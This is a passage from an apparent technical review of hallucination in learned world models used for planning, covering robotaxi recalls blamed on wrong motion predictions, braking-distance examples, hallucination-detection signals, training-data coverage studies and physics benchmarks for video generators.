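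In Metaworld, the problem was the model's predictions rather than the scoring rule. When Jia and colleagues applied the rule to images of what actually happened in the simulator, it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, compared with 54%, hardly better than chance, when they applied it to the model's predictions. The planner did better without the model. Averaging the 30 most similar human or scripted demonstrations and carrying out the result solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

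Searching harder can therefore help when the model is accurate and the planner has missed a good action. But a model's accuracy can change even when the task stays the same. Developers often reduce a model's numerical precision to save computing power, and with the PushT models at reduced precision, failures on that task also came mainly from misleading predictions. The failures in these experiments were missed goals, not injuries, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it causes harm.

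An overoptimistic prediction does not prove that the planner has exploited the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample candidate plans with planners that use the model's gradients to improve a plan directly. Using gradients could make the model's errors easier to exploit. With a ten-step horizon, every planner overestimated its reward by between 2.05 and 2.19. The researchers had expected some optimism because their training method deliberately skews the estimate of long-term reward upwards. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at longer horizons, but the planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

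Selection can also exploit errors in the component that scores predicted futures. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested scorers that had learned a reward from preference labels. One scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out labelled data, but its scores for the 256 actions the planner was considering had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. A scorer that is accurate on recorded data can therefore be nearly useless for ranking the actions a planner is considering.

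### How delay makes a collision unavoidable

Most planners carry out only the first part of a plan and then plan again from new observations, so a later prediction can correct an earlier one. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that without this correction, a planner may steer toward situations where prediction errors make the expected rewards unrealistically high. But replanning can't recover the distance a vehicle has already travelled.

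Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its path 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration:

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

This leaves 11.25 metres, which the car covers in 0.75 seconds. If false-safe predictions keep the car at its current speed for longer than that, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h if braking starts after one second, and at about 42 km/h if it starts after 1.5 seconds.

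Real systems have less time than this because brakes take time to respond. A response time of 0.3 seconds would reduce the margin from 0.75 to 0.45 seconds. Wang and colleagues include such a delay in their example of the robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. By the time the robot acts on the right information, it may be too late to stop. Speed matters even more, because at 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 33 metres, and the car couldn't stop for the pedestrian even if it braked at once.

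Whether replanning helps depends on why the prediction was wrong. Suppose the car in the first example makes a new prediction every quarter of a second, and that the collision becomes unavoidable only after four false-safe predictions in a row. If each prediction had an independent 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance of four misses in a row would be 0.16%. If the misses all had the same cause, such as a type of vehicle missing from the training data, the chance could be close to 20%, because every new image would still show a vehicle the model was not trained on.

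Shorter rollouts would reduce compounding errors, but they can fail to show a collision until it is too late to stop. At 15 metres per second, a one-second rollout covers only 15 metres, while the car needs 18.75 metres to stop. The rollout has to extend beyond 1.25 seconds to show the collision in time. A two-second rollout would reach the pedestrian from the car's starting position, but it gives the errors 20 steps to grow.

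### Recalls that blame a wrong motion prediction

Wrong predictions have caused collisions on public roads. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, three American robotaxi companies, each recalled software for this reason and filed a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA listed inaccurate prediction of other vehicles' movements as the problem in its letters to all three companies.

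The faulty software was motion predictors, which forecast where other road users will go, not generative world models, which generate whole scenes in response to an action. The recalls are therefore evidence that a wrong prediction can lead a real vehicle into a collision, but not that generative models cause such collisions or that a planner exploited a model's errors.

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus that had two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covered 300 vehicles, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car began braking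 too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour (The Robot Report). This is similar to the braking example because the car did respond, but only after it had used up the available distance.

Waymo's case shows how the same error can recur. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup extended into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software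 after crashes in Phoenix*. The second car had the same software as the first, so it provided no independent protection once the situation, which Waymo called exceptionally rare, arose.

In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car after its software wrongly predicted the car's path. The car was edging out of a driveway, and the software predicted that it would continue into the robotaxi's lane. According to the company's account in Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. But the car stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi hit it despite braking hard. The wrong prediction was a false alarm about the robotaxi's original lane, and it made steering right look safer than it was.

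Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, described the prediction as "inaccurately confident". A planner that gave more weight to the possibility of the other car stopping might have kept more room to respond. Nobody was injured. After simulations and further analysis, Zoox concluded that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, and it kept its driverless cars off faster routes until it had updated the software.

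## The case that hallucination comes from gaps in training data

After two of its cars hit the towed pickup, Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare. Recorded data contain few examples of rare situations, and Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly for this reason. They reject the explanation that hallucination is mostly an architectural flaw that larger networks and more computing power would fix. If they are right, developers can predict hallucination, because a model's own computations become less stable where data are sparse. Developers can also prevent much of it by adding the missing data.

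### MMBench2 and the model trained on it

To test this, researchers need to know exactly what data a model was trained on, and they need a way to find out what really follows an action missing from that data. Hansen and Wang built the MMBench2 dataset for this purpose. It contains 65,600 recorded episodes, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. Every recording includes the true actions and rewards, and every task has a live simulator in which researchers can try other actions. Some recordings show expert programs, and others show random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions or people playing with a keyboard.

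The researchers trained a world model on 200 of the tasks and held back ten. The 350-million-parameter model closely follows the design of Dreamer 4. A tokenizer, which is an encoder and decoder trained together, turns each image into a latent state and back. A second network uses diffusion to predict the next latent state from the past and the action.

### Three signals of hallucination

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that a machine can compute while it operates, without knowing the right answer. The round-trip residual takes the predicted latent state ẑ, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much has changed:

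u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If the predicted scene contains a made-up object that the tokenizer cannot represent well, the second encoding should differ from the first.

Flow instability measures whether the model settles on an answer as it removes noise. After each step k, the model has an estimate x̂ₖ of the final, noise-free result. Hansen and Wang define the signal in words, which amount to:

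u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖ over the second half of the steps

An estimate that keeps moving late in the process suggests that the past and the action give the model little to go on.

The variance across noise seeds compares N predictions that start from different random noise but share the same past and action. If z̄ is their average, it is:

u_s = (1/N) Σ ‖ẑₙ − z̄‖²

All three signals rise when a lot is happening on screen, even if the model is accurate. The researchers therefore divide each signal by m, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next. Suppose a fast arcade game has a raw signal of 0.6 and an m of 0.5, while a slow pushing task has a raw signal of 0.3 and an m of 0.1. After division, the game scores 1.2 and the pushing task scores 3, so the pushing task is the greater concern even though its raw signal is lower.

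To check the signals, Hansen and Wang ran the model on about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences from the 200 training tasks. For each rollout, they measured how much more accurate the model's images were than a frozen frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this gain, so rollouts with higher signals tended to be worse.

They also tested how well each signal detects ignored actions and divergent rollouts. Each score below is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

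| Signal | Ignored action | Divergent rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detects divergent rollouts about as well as the three signals do. One likely reason is that a frozen frame is hard to beat when little moves, so quiet scenes often count as divergent. Dividing the signals by motion also raises them in quiet scenes. Some of the 0.80 correlation may therefore come from how Hansen and Wang measured failure. They treat agreement among three different signals as evidence that they found something real, but all three are divided by motion. Their case is stronger for ignored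 actions, where each signal clearly detects them better than motion alone does.

The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that gaps in training data cause hallucination. If the claim is right, direct measures of data coverage should predict hallucination well, but both are worse at finding divergent rollouts than the model's internal signals. A defender can answer that these measures are crude, since a thousand frames of a swinging pendulum give a high frame count but cover very few situations. Hansen and Wang also mapped four tasks in detail and found the highest round-trip residuals near the edges of the region the training data covered.

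### Rebalancing the data and collecting more

The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data and measuring the effect on errors. MMBench2's training set has 260 episodes per task, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so drawing frames at random samples the longest tasks 40 times as often as the shortest. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task equally likely to be drawn, which they call coverage-aware sampling. Image accuracy in rollouts was then 0.88 decibels higher than with the base model, the shuffle ratio was 0.29 higher, and all three hallucination signals were lower.

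Part of this gain could come from the additional training. In a comparison run with the same number of training steps, the researchers rebalanced the data for the tokenizer but not for the dynamics network. Rollouts improved by 0.42 decibels, and the shuffle ratio rose by only 0.02. Rebalancing the dynamics network's data therefore accounts for roughly half of the rollout gain and nearly all of the improved response to actions.

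Rebalancing has limited use for driving because it makes rare tasks more frequent, but not rare moments within a task. Someone would first have to find and label those moments, such as the few seconds of a drive in which a child runs out between parked cars. Rebalancing also cannot supply missing data. It left reconstruction and rollout accuracy almost unchanged on the ten held-back tasks.

For each of those tasks, the researchers collected 50 new episodes, then trained the model further on a mixture of the ten new tasks and ten old ones. They compared several ways of choosing actions during collection. In the "curiosity" method, the world model simulates candidate action sequences and the machine carries out the one with the highest predicted round-trip residual, so the new data come from where the model is probably wrong. The table gives results on the ten new tasks. The planning score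 measures how well a planner performs with the model, from 0 to 1. A machine taking random actions scores 0.118.

| New data | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain over frozen frame (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert program | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
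| Human play | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 37.91 | +4.02 | 0.390 |

After training on just fifty episodes per task, a model that had reconstructed the wrong scene predicted the new tasks fairly well. With data collected through curiosity, the planner reached about 90% of the score it achieved with expert or human data. The researchers tested it on only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

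But adding recordings in which nobody acted made the planner do worse than it did with no new data, even though it doubled the score for reconstruction accuracy. Such recordings show what a scene looks like but very little about what actions do in it.

Curiosity is also risky outside a simulator, because a real vehicle that followed the method would carry out the manoeuvre whose outcome its model was least able to predict. Developers would have to do this on a closed track or in a conventional simulator, which may not include the situations missing from their training data.

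### Why the missing data are often missing actions

Recorded driving has a gap that more hours of the same recordings cannot fill, because it never shows what would have followed a different action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of why this matters. Suppose that in every recorded situation x the action was always π(x), and that a model f(x, a) predicts whether the task will succeed. Then a second model, which never looks at the action, fits the data exactly as well:

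h(x) = f(x, π(x))

Training on these data alone gives no reason to prefer the model that uses the action. The proof does not show that a real network will ignore the action, since it may learn something from similar situations where people acted differently. Still, the proof is consistent with Feng and Ao's finding that DrivingWorld inferred the car's motion from past images and hardly used the command.

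Xu and colleagues tried to fill this gap in robot models that other developers had released. They took successful demonstrations, changed the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. Before training on the results, one model gave success-like scores to about 80% of 484 held-out failures in a set of simulated tasks. Afterwards, the share was between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In tests with a physical robot arm that moved a cup, the model predicted a success-like future for 27 of 30 failing actions before the training and 10 of 30 after it.

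The kind of failure mattered more than the number. With 140 failures in each case, the gap between the scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered demonstrations but only 0.014 with fresh failures by the robot's own policy. The researchers suggest that altered demonstrations help because each begins the same way as a success, which lets the model compare two actions from the same starting point, but they have not ruled out that other differences between the two sets explain the result.

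After the repair, the model wrongly marked 38% of successful actions in the simulated tasks as failures, up from 31%. Training on the cup did not clearly help with a cube, and in another set of simulated tasks, some of the repaired models controlled the robot worse than before. A dropped cup is also an easy failure to produce, unlike a crash.

Other experiments also support the view that variety matters more than volume. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two training sets for a robot world model, each with the same 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 additional episodes. The additional episodes came from a policy with varied behaviour in one set and a policy with narrower behaviour in the other. The model trained on the varied set had lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks. *OnlineWM* (2026) reports better control of generated video after training on examples chosen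 to expose a model's errors about particular actions.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, connect coverage to the quality of decisions. They measure regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. For a planner that always takes the action its model rates highest, they use the bound:

regret ≤ ε · ‖α* − α‖

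Here ε is the model's error in rating actions, measured on the training data. For each situation and action, α is how often the planner takes the action divided by how often it occurs in the data, and α* is the same ratio for an ideal planner. If drivers swerved in 1 of 200 similar recorded moments and the planner always swerves, α is 200. When α is this large, a small average error can allow a large regret. The bound multiplies the error by these ratios, so a more accurate model also helps, and data is not the only remedy.

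The researchers made training sets in which a robot nearly always took a default action. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is an average random one. On a simulated pushing task where only 0.5% of the clips showed other actions, regret was about 0.73, and reweighting the existing clips did not help. Adding 300 clips where data were missing lowered regret to about 0.30. Adding 300 clips of the robot's usual behaviour lowered it to 0.38, as did adding clips from places where the model was most uncertain.

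This last result supports the view that hallucination comes from gaps in training data, but it weakens the case for letting the model choose its own data. The model's uncertainty was a worse guide to what the data lacked than a count of which actions were missing. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as counting (0.31), though Kim and colleagues point out that nearly every action needed data in this test.

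### The knowledge boundary

Liu and colleagues give the region where a model can be trusted a name, the "knowledge boundary". Inside it, predictions are reliable, and beyond it, rollouts turn into hallucinations. The researchers estimate where the boundary lies by training five small networks alongside a Dreamer model. Each network predicts the next encoded image from the same state s and action a, and the spread of their answers measures epistemic uncertainty:

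u(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

K is the number of networks, fₖ is the prediction of network k, and f̄ is the average prediction. The policy gets a bonus for visiting states where u is high, which brings in data from just beyond the boundary. The system also uses u to choose which imagined rollouts the policy may learn from. It counts a state as risky if u is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of the rollout, and it discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky. It uses a separate average for each step because uncertainty normally grows as a rollout gets longer, and a single threshold would throw out useful long rollouts.

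Liu and colleagues tested the method on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reported the severity of crashes as well as reward. Their policy earned more reward than the standard Dreamer policy (476 against 375) and drove further (502 metres against 391), but its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449). If crash intensity adds up over a drive, the longer distance could explain the increase, since both rose by roughly a quarter, but crash intensity per metre still hardly improved. Better coverage did not by itself make the policy drive more safely.

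### Video from outside the fleet

A company's vehicles may never record a flooded underpass or a horse on a motorway, but somebody has probably filmed one. Supporters of the data view can therefore argue that training a model on a very broad collection of video will cover situations that a fleet never encountered. The same reasoning motivates training driving models on accident videos.

Hansen and Wang offer some evidence for the visual part of this argument. Their own tokenizer did far worse on unfamiliar tasks, but a ready-made one from the video model Wan 2.1, trained on much broader data, scored 36.5 decibels on familiar tasks and 36.6 on unfamiliar ones. Their tokenizer overtook it on the unfamiliar tasks only after further training.

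A tokenizer, however, only compresses and restores images. Ordinary video can show what a flooded road looks like, but it usually comes without a record of the steering and braking, so a model can learn much less from it about how a particular car will respond there. Broad video helps most with perceptual hallucination and least with cases where the model ignores actions.

### How far the conclusion reaches

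Hansen and Wang varied the data and kept the model's design largely fixed, so their results show that better data reduce hallucination but not whether a different architecture would too. They also acknowledge that all their tasks are simulated, and that the findings may not hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view. Xu and colleagues' work with a robot arm partly addresses the doubt about real robots. Kim and colleagues found that coverage still helped to identify good decisions made with CogVideoX-2B, a video model with about two billion parameters.

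MMBench2 does not measure harm. Its main outcomes are image accuracy and task reward, and a model could improve on both while still leaving out a pedestrian the planner must avoid. Hansen and Wang could reply that a planner depends on the same predictions whatever it is trying to avoid, so reducing errors in general should reduce dangerous ones too. That is reasonable if the new data include dangerous situations, but an average over ordinary episodes would hardly show whether they do.

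The claim that hallucination is predictable also needs testing far from the training data, where it matters most. The correlation of 0.80 comes from new recordings of familiar tasks. The average round-trip residual was almost three times as high on the ten unfamiliar tasks as on ten familiar ones, so this signal reacted to unfamiliar scenes. But other signals may fail there. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured disagreement among five separately trained predictors for a simulated running robot. The disagreement's rank correlation with prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.03 when they were random.

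A change in the world after training is even harder to detect. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The model's measure of uncertainty stayed low throughout. The car's position and steering were familiar from training, but the result of steering had changed, and a signal computed only from the model's predictions cannot be used to detect that change.

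Defenders of the data view can still call this a coverage gap. Wang and colleagues count changed physical conditions as a coverage failure if the training data did not include them, and the slippery zone fits that rule. The gap may therefore have caused the error, but the claim about prediction still fails because the warning signal missed the gap. The view could also become impossible to refute if every error counts as proof of missing data. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having a separate class for errors that occur despite adequate coverage. The errors of Feng and Ao's driving models may belong in that class, since further training on retimed drives recovered at most half of the correct response to speed, though a defender could say that the retimed drives were still too few or too artificial.

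## The case that video prediction alone does not learn physics

Developers train a video model to produce frames that resemble recorded ones. A model can do this well by learning that cups fall and that cars slow down before red lights, without representing mass, friction or force. Zeng and colleagues judge that current video generators work roughly this way, capturing regularities that accompany physical behaviour but containing nothing that enforces physical laws. Researchers who take this view doubt that more video alone will make such models safe to plan with. They want developers to build physical structure into the models or check the output against physical measurements.

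### The argument for physical grounding

In their January survey *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) use the term "visual conflation" for the assumption that a model that generates realistic video must have captured physical and causal dynamics. They classify blurred textures and inconsistent lighting as perceptual hallucinations, which they regard as merely aesthetic. Dynamical hallucinations look plausible but break a physical or causal law, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. What Hansen and Wang call a perceptual hallucination, such as the wrong maze, fits neither category well, and an error like a missing pedestrian can be as dangerous as one that breaks a physical law.

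Chen and Zhu mainly worry about drift in systems that try to improve their world model by training it further on its own rollouts. If a small error makes those rollouts easier to predict, the extra training can reinforce it, and the model may settle on dynamics that are self-consistent but physically impossible. In their example, a model stops modeling friction because leaving it out reduces its prediction error. They propose "physical anchoring", which uses known physical laws to limit what the model can learn.

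Anchoring can be explicit or implicit. Chen and Zhu describe PIN-WM, a robot model that contains the equations of rigid-body motion, so training can adjust only physically meaningful quantities. RoboScape learns to predict video, depth and the movement of key points together, so each has to agree with the others. Chen and Zhu also count V-JEPA as anchored, although it learns from ordinary video without built-in equations. It predicts latent states instead of pixels and appears to learn that hidden objects continue to exist. If V-JEPA does count, the objection is to training a model to reproduce pixels, not to learning from video in general.

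The survey contains no experiments of its own, and Chen and Zhu concede that the field has no generally accepted measure of physical correctness.

### Copying the nearest training case

To find out whether a model has learned a physical law, researchers need to test it in situations outside its training data where they know the right answer. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) did this with a two-dimensional simulator. Its videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling while moving sideways. The researchers trained diffusion models with 22.5 to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each kind. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the speeds in the generated video and compared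 them with the simulator's.

Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the models were almost perfect. For constant motion, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, while the measuring program produced an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, more than 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew. A 456-million-parameter model did no better.

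Kang and colleagues concluded from further tests that the models copy the nearest training case, matching it by colour first, then size, speed and shape. They trained one model on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then showed it slower ones. The generated balls sped up towards the training range, although nothing had pushed them. When the training set also included mirrored videos, some slow balls suddenly turned round, apparently because the closest match in the training data was a ball moving the other way. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square straight after the opening frames. The researchers found no exception in 1,400 tests of this kind.

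A driving model that did this could be dangerous because it would predict that unusual events will unfold more like ordinary ones. If its training data contained only cyclists riding at 15 to 25 km/h, it might predict that a cyclist approaching at 40 km/h would slow down and that the junction would still be clear when the car arrived.

Some of the results also fit the view that gaps in training data cause hallucination. When the untrained speeds lay in a narrow gap between trained ones, the model handled most of them correctly. In the collision videos, errors were small for combinations of speeds that the training data surrounded and large outside that region. One remedy would be to collect enough data to surround every situation a machine will meet, but Kang and colleagues doubt that this is practical for robots, because speed, viewpoint, joint position, background and task can all vary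 at once.

They also found an error that more video might not fix. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, a difference of about one pixel decided whether it could pass through, and the model generated a plausible but wrong outcome. A car's camera images can also leave out decisive information, such as how slippery the road is.

### Physics scores in 2025 and 2026

Kang and colleagues used small models and very simple scenes, so newer tests of large commercial and open models are a better guide to current performance. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments on solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. A model receives the start of an experiment and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated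 video and the real recording, and measures how far their pixels differ. Motamed and colleagues found that the models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of them. The models' ranking changed after corrections. The corrected score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the generated video matches the recording as closely as a second real take of the experiment does. In the main comparison, the scores were 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video, 33.4 for HunyuanVideo 1.5, 32.2 for Wan 2.2, 29.1 for Cosmos3-Nano, 26.5 for Sora 2 and 25.3 for P-Video.

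Sora 2's results show how much these scores can depend on things other than physics. With the original instructions, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not explain it. Clearer instructions reduced unwanted camera movement and raised the April score to 26.5. A developer who tested the online service in October could not have relied on the result in December.

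Physics-IQ can also penalise a generated video that obeys the laws but differs from the recording. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by comparing two objects in the same generated video. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical ramps should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale of the scene or the frame rate. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times, the score is:

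S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If the blocks arrive after two and three seconds, S is 0.8, so a fairly high score is possible even with a large error. For thrown objects and for momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct one of the two objects travels further. The table shows three of the eight types of test and the average over all eight.

| Model | Gravity | Friction | Momentum | Average of all eight |
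|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Omni | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. In the momentum test, balls roll down a ramp and hit blocks, and a ball released from higher up should push its block further. Guessing which block goes further would be right about half the time, so scores below 0.08 suggest a more basic failure, such as blocks that do not move when struck. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest only that interactions between several objects are harder to model.

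They also asked four models that interpret images and text to judge whether videos obeyed the laws. The best model was right 66% of the time, and the others were right 50% to 55% of the time. These results are a reason for caution about automated physics scores, including those that Baraldi and colleagues obtained from such a model.

These benchmarks are weaker evidence about driving models than about video generators in general, because the models tested receive an image and a text description, not a steering or braking command. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple might fall in a generated video because the model has captured the dynamics or only because the text described the fall.

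### Which violations matter for collisions

*WorldModelBench* (2025) checks five laws and gives one point for each law a video obeys. A model that draws water badly therefore loses as much as one that lets solid objects pass through each other, although the second error is far more dangerous for a car. For collisions, what matters is whether the error changes where an object is, when it is there, or how quickly the vehicle can stop or turn. The same law can be involved in both harmless and dangerous errors:

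| Law | Dangerous violation | Mostly cosmetic violation |
|---|---|---|
| Objects do not start or stop moving without a force | The car ahead speeds up for no reason, which makes the gap look safe | A roadside leaf changes direction |
| Solid objects keep their mass and shape | A cyclist shrinks or disappears | The lettering on a lorry warps |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | The ego vehicle drives through a pedestrian without an impact | Branches merge in a distant hedge |
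| Unsupported objects fall | A load that slides off a lorry stays in the air above the lane | A traffic light floats slightly above its pole |
| Liquids flow naturally | Standing water drains away before the car reaches it, so the road looks dry | A splash has the wrong shape |

The danger of a violation also depends on the program that checks the rollout. If the ego vehicle passes through a pedestrian, a program that checks for the visible effects of a crash may find none, while one that checks whether the two shapes overlap would still report a collision. Even bad lighting, which Chen and Zhu call aesthetic, can matter if it keeps the program from detecting the pedestrian.

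A low Physics-IQ score is weak evidence that a model predicts collisions badly, because the benchmark includes experiments with magnets and mirrors. Principia's friction and momentum tests are more relevant, since friction affects stopping distance and momentum affects what happens after an impact. But neither test covers what driving most often requires, which is predicting whether two objects will collide.

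### IMPLY: checking rollouts against a real object

A predicted movement can obey every law of physics and still be wrong for the particular object. *IMPLY* (Mehta and Baviskar, September 2026) tests for this error in a simulated scene where a puck strikes an object, making it slide. The distance depends on the object's mass m and friction μ. One slide is not enough to identify both, because a heavy, slippery object may slide as far as a lighter, rougher one, but slides at several speeds narrow down the possibilities.

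The method works backwards from distance to physical properties. Mehta and Baviskar first ran a conventional simulator for many combinations of speed, mass and friction, which gave them a function f(v, m, μ) for the logarithm of the slide distance. The world model then generates rollouts at several speeds vₖ, and a program reads off each predicted distance d̂ₖ. A search finds the single mass and friction that fit all the rollouts best, by making this sum as small as possible:

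Σ (f(vₖ, m, μ) − log d̂ₖ)²

The typical error that remains is the self-disagreement. It is low when all the rollouts describe the same object, but that object may not be the real one. IMPLY therefore adds two calibration pushes, which the machine has actually observed, with speeds uⱼ and distances dⱼ:

Σ (f(uⱼ, m, μ) − log dⱼ)² + Σ (f(vₖ, m, μ) − log d̂ₖ)²

The anchored disagreement is the error that remains after this second fit. For example, a heavy box might slide 20 millimetres in a real push that would move a typical box 60 millimetres. If a model always predicts the motion of a typical box, its rollouts will agree perfectly with each other and pass a self-consistency check. But no single box could slide the typical distance in the rollouts and only a third of that distance in the real pushes, so the anchored disagreement rises.

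Mehta and Baviskar first tried the method on four artificial models with known faults, using 200 objects:

| Artificial model | Self-disagreement | Anchored disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true physics | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Changes the object's physics between rollouts | 0.310 | 0.276 |
| Ignores the object and predicts a typical slide | 0.006 | 0.165 |
| Predicts that nothing moves | 4.715 | 4.114 |

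They then tested V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA that takes actions as input, after training it further on 1,500 simulated episodes. For 300 new objects, its predicted slides correlated at 0.91 with the true ones when it received calibration pushes from the same object, and at 0.05 when the pushes came from another object. Self-disagreement was almost the same in both cases (0.159 and 0.153). It was lower with the right pushes for only 52% of the objects, hardly better than chance, while anchored disagreement was lower for 73%.

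IMPLY uses these scores to choose one set of rollouts and reject the rest. Mehta and Baviskar gave it three sets for each object, generated with the right calibration pushes, the wrong ones or none. Choosing the set with the lowest anchored disagreement gave an average error of 0.306 in the logarithm of the distance. The best possible choice would have given 0.303, and choosing by self-disagreement gave 0.463. Mehta and Baviskar did not test a cutoff above which a machine should reject every set. A safety filter would need one, because all the available rollouts may be wrong.

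The same simulator supplied the function f and the correct answers, so the experiment does not show how well IMPLY works when the simulator is inaccurate. IMPLY also requires the machine to have observed the object being pushed. A robot arm can gently push a box before lifting it, and a car might estimate the road's grip from its earlier braking, but the car cannot bump into a pedestrian to test how they will move.

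Mehta and Baviskar also adapted Cosmos-Predict2, a video model, to the same scene. Its videos looked faithful, but the box in them slid 26 millimetres at every commanded speed, while the true distance ranged from 26 to 159 millimetres. They did not score this model with IMPLY because its predictions did not depend on the action.

### Better scores from scale, and errors in built-in physics

Those who favour scale and wider data can point to another result from Kang and colleagues, who also tested models on more complicated videos in which several kinds of objects fell and collided. When the researchers increased the number of object combinations in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that people judged physically impossible fell from 67% to 10% for new combinations. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, the share was 24%. Kang and colleagues credit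 variety more than volume, although the number of training videos also rose tenfold.

Larger models did better in *Principia* too, even though Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that size does not improve physical consistency. The average score rose from 0.15 for the smaller Cosmos model to 0.20 for the larger one, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for the Wan models, but the momentum score fell in both families. Changes to training can also help. *Looking Ahead* (October 2026) reports that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict further into the future raised its Physics-IQ Verified score from 27.6 to 30.9, only about four points below Grok Imagine Video.

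These gains weaken the claim that video models have reached a fixed limit, but they do not show that the models are ready for planning. If 10% of rollouts are physically impossible, a planner that compares 50 rollouts will consider about five impossible ones, and it may choose one of them because the impossible event makes the action look safe.

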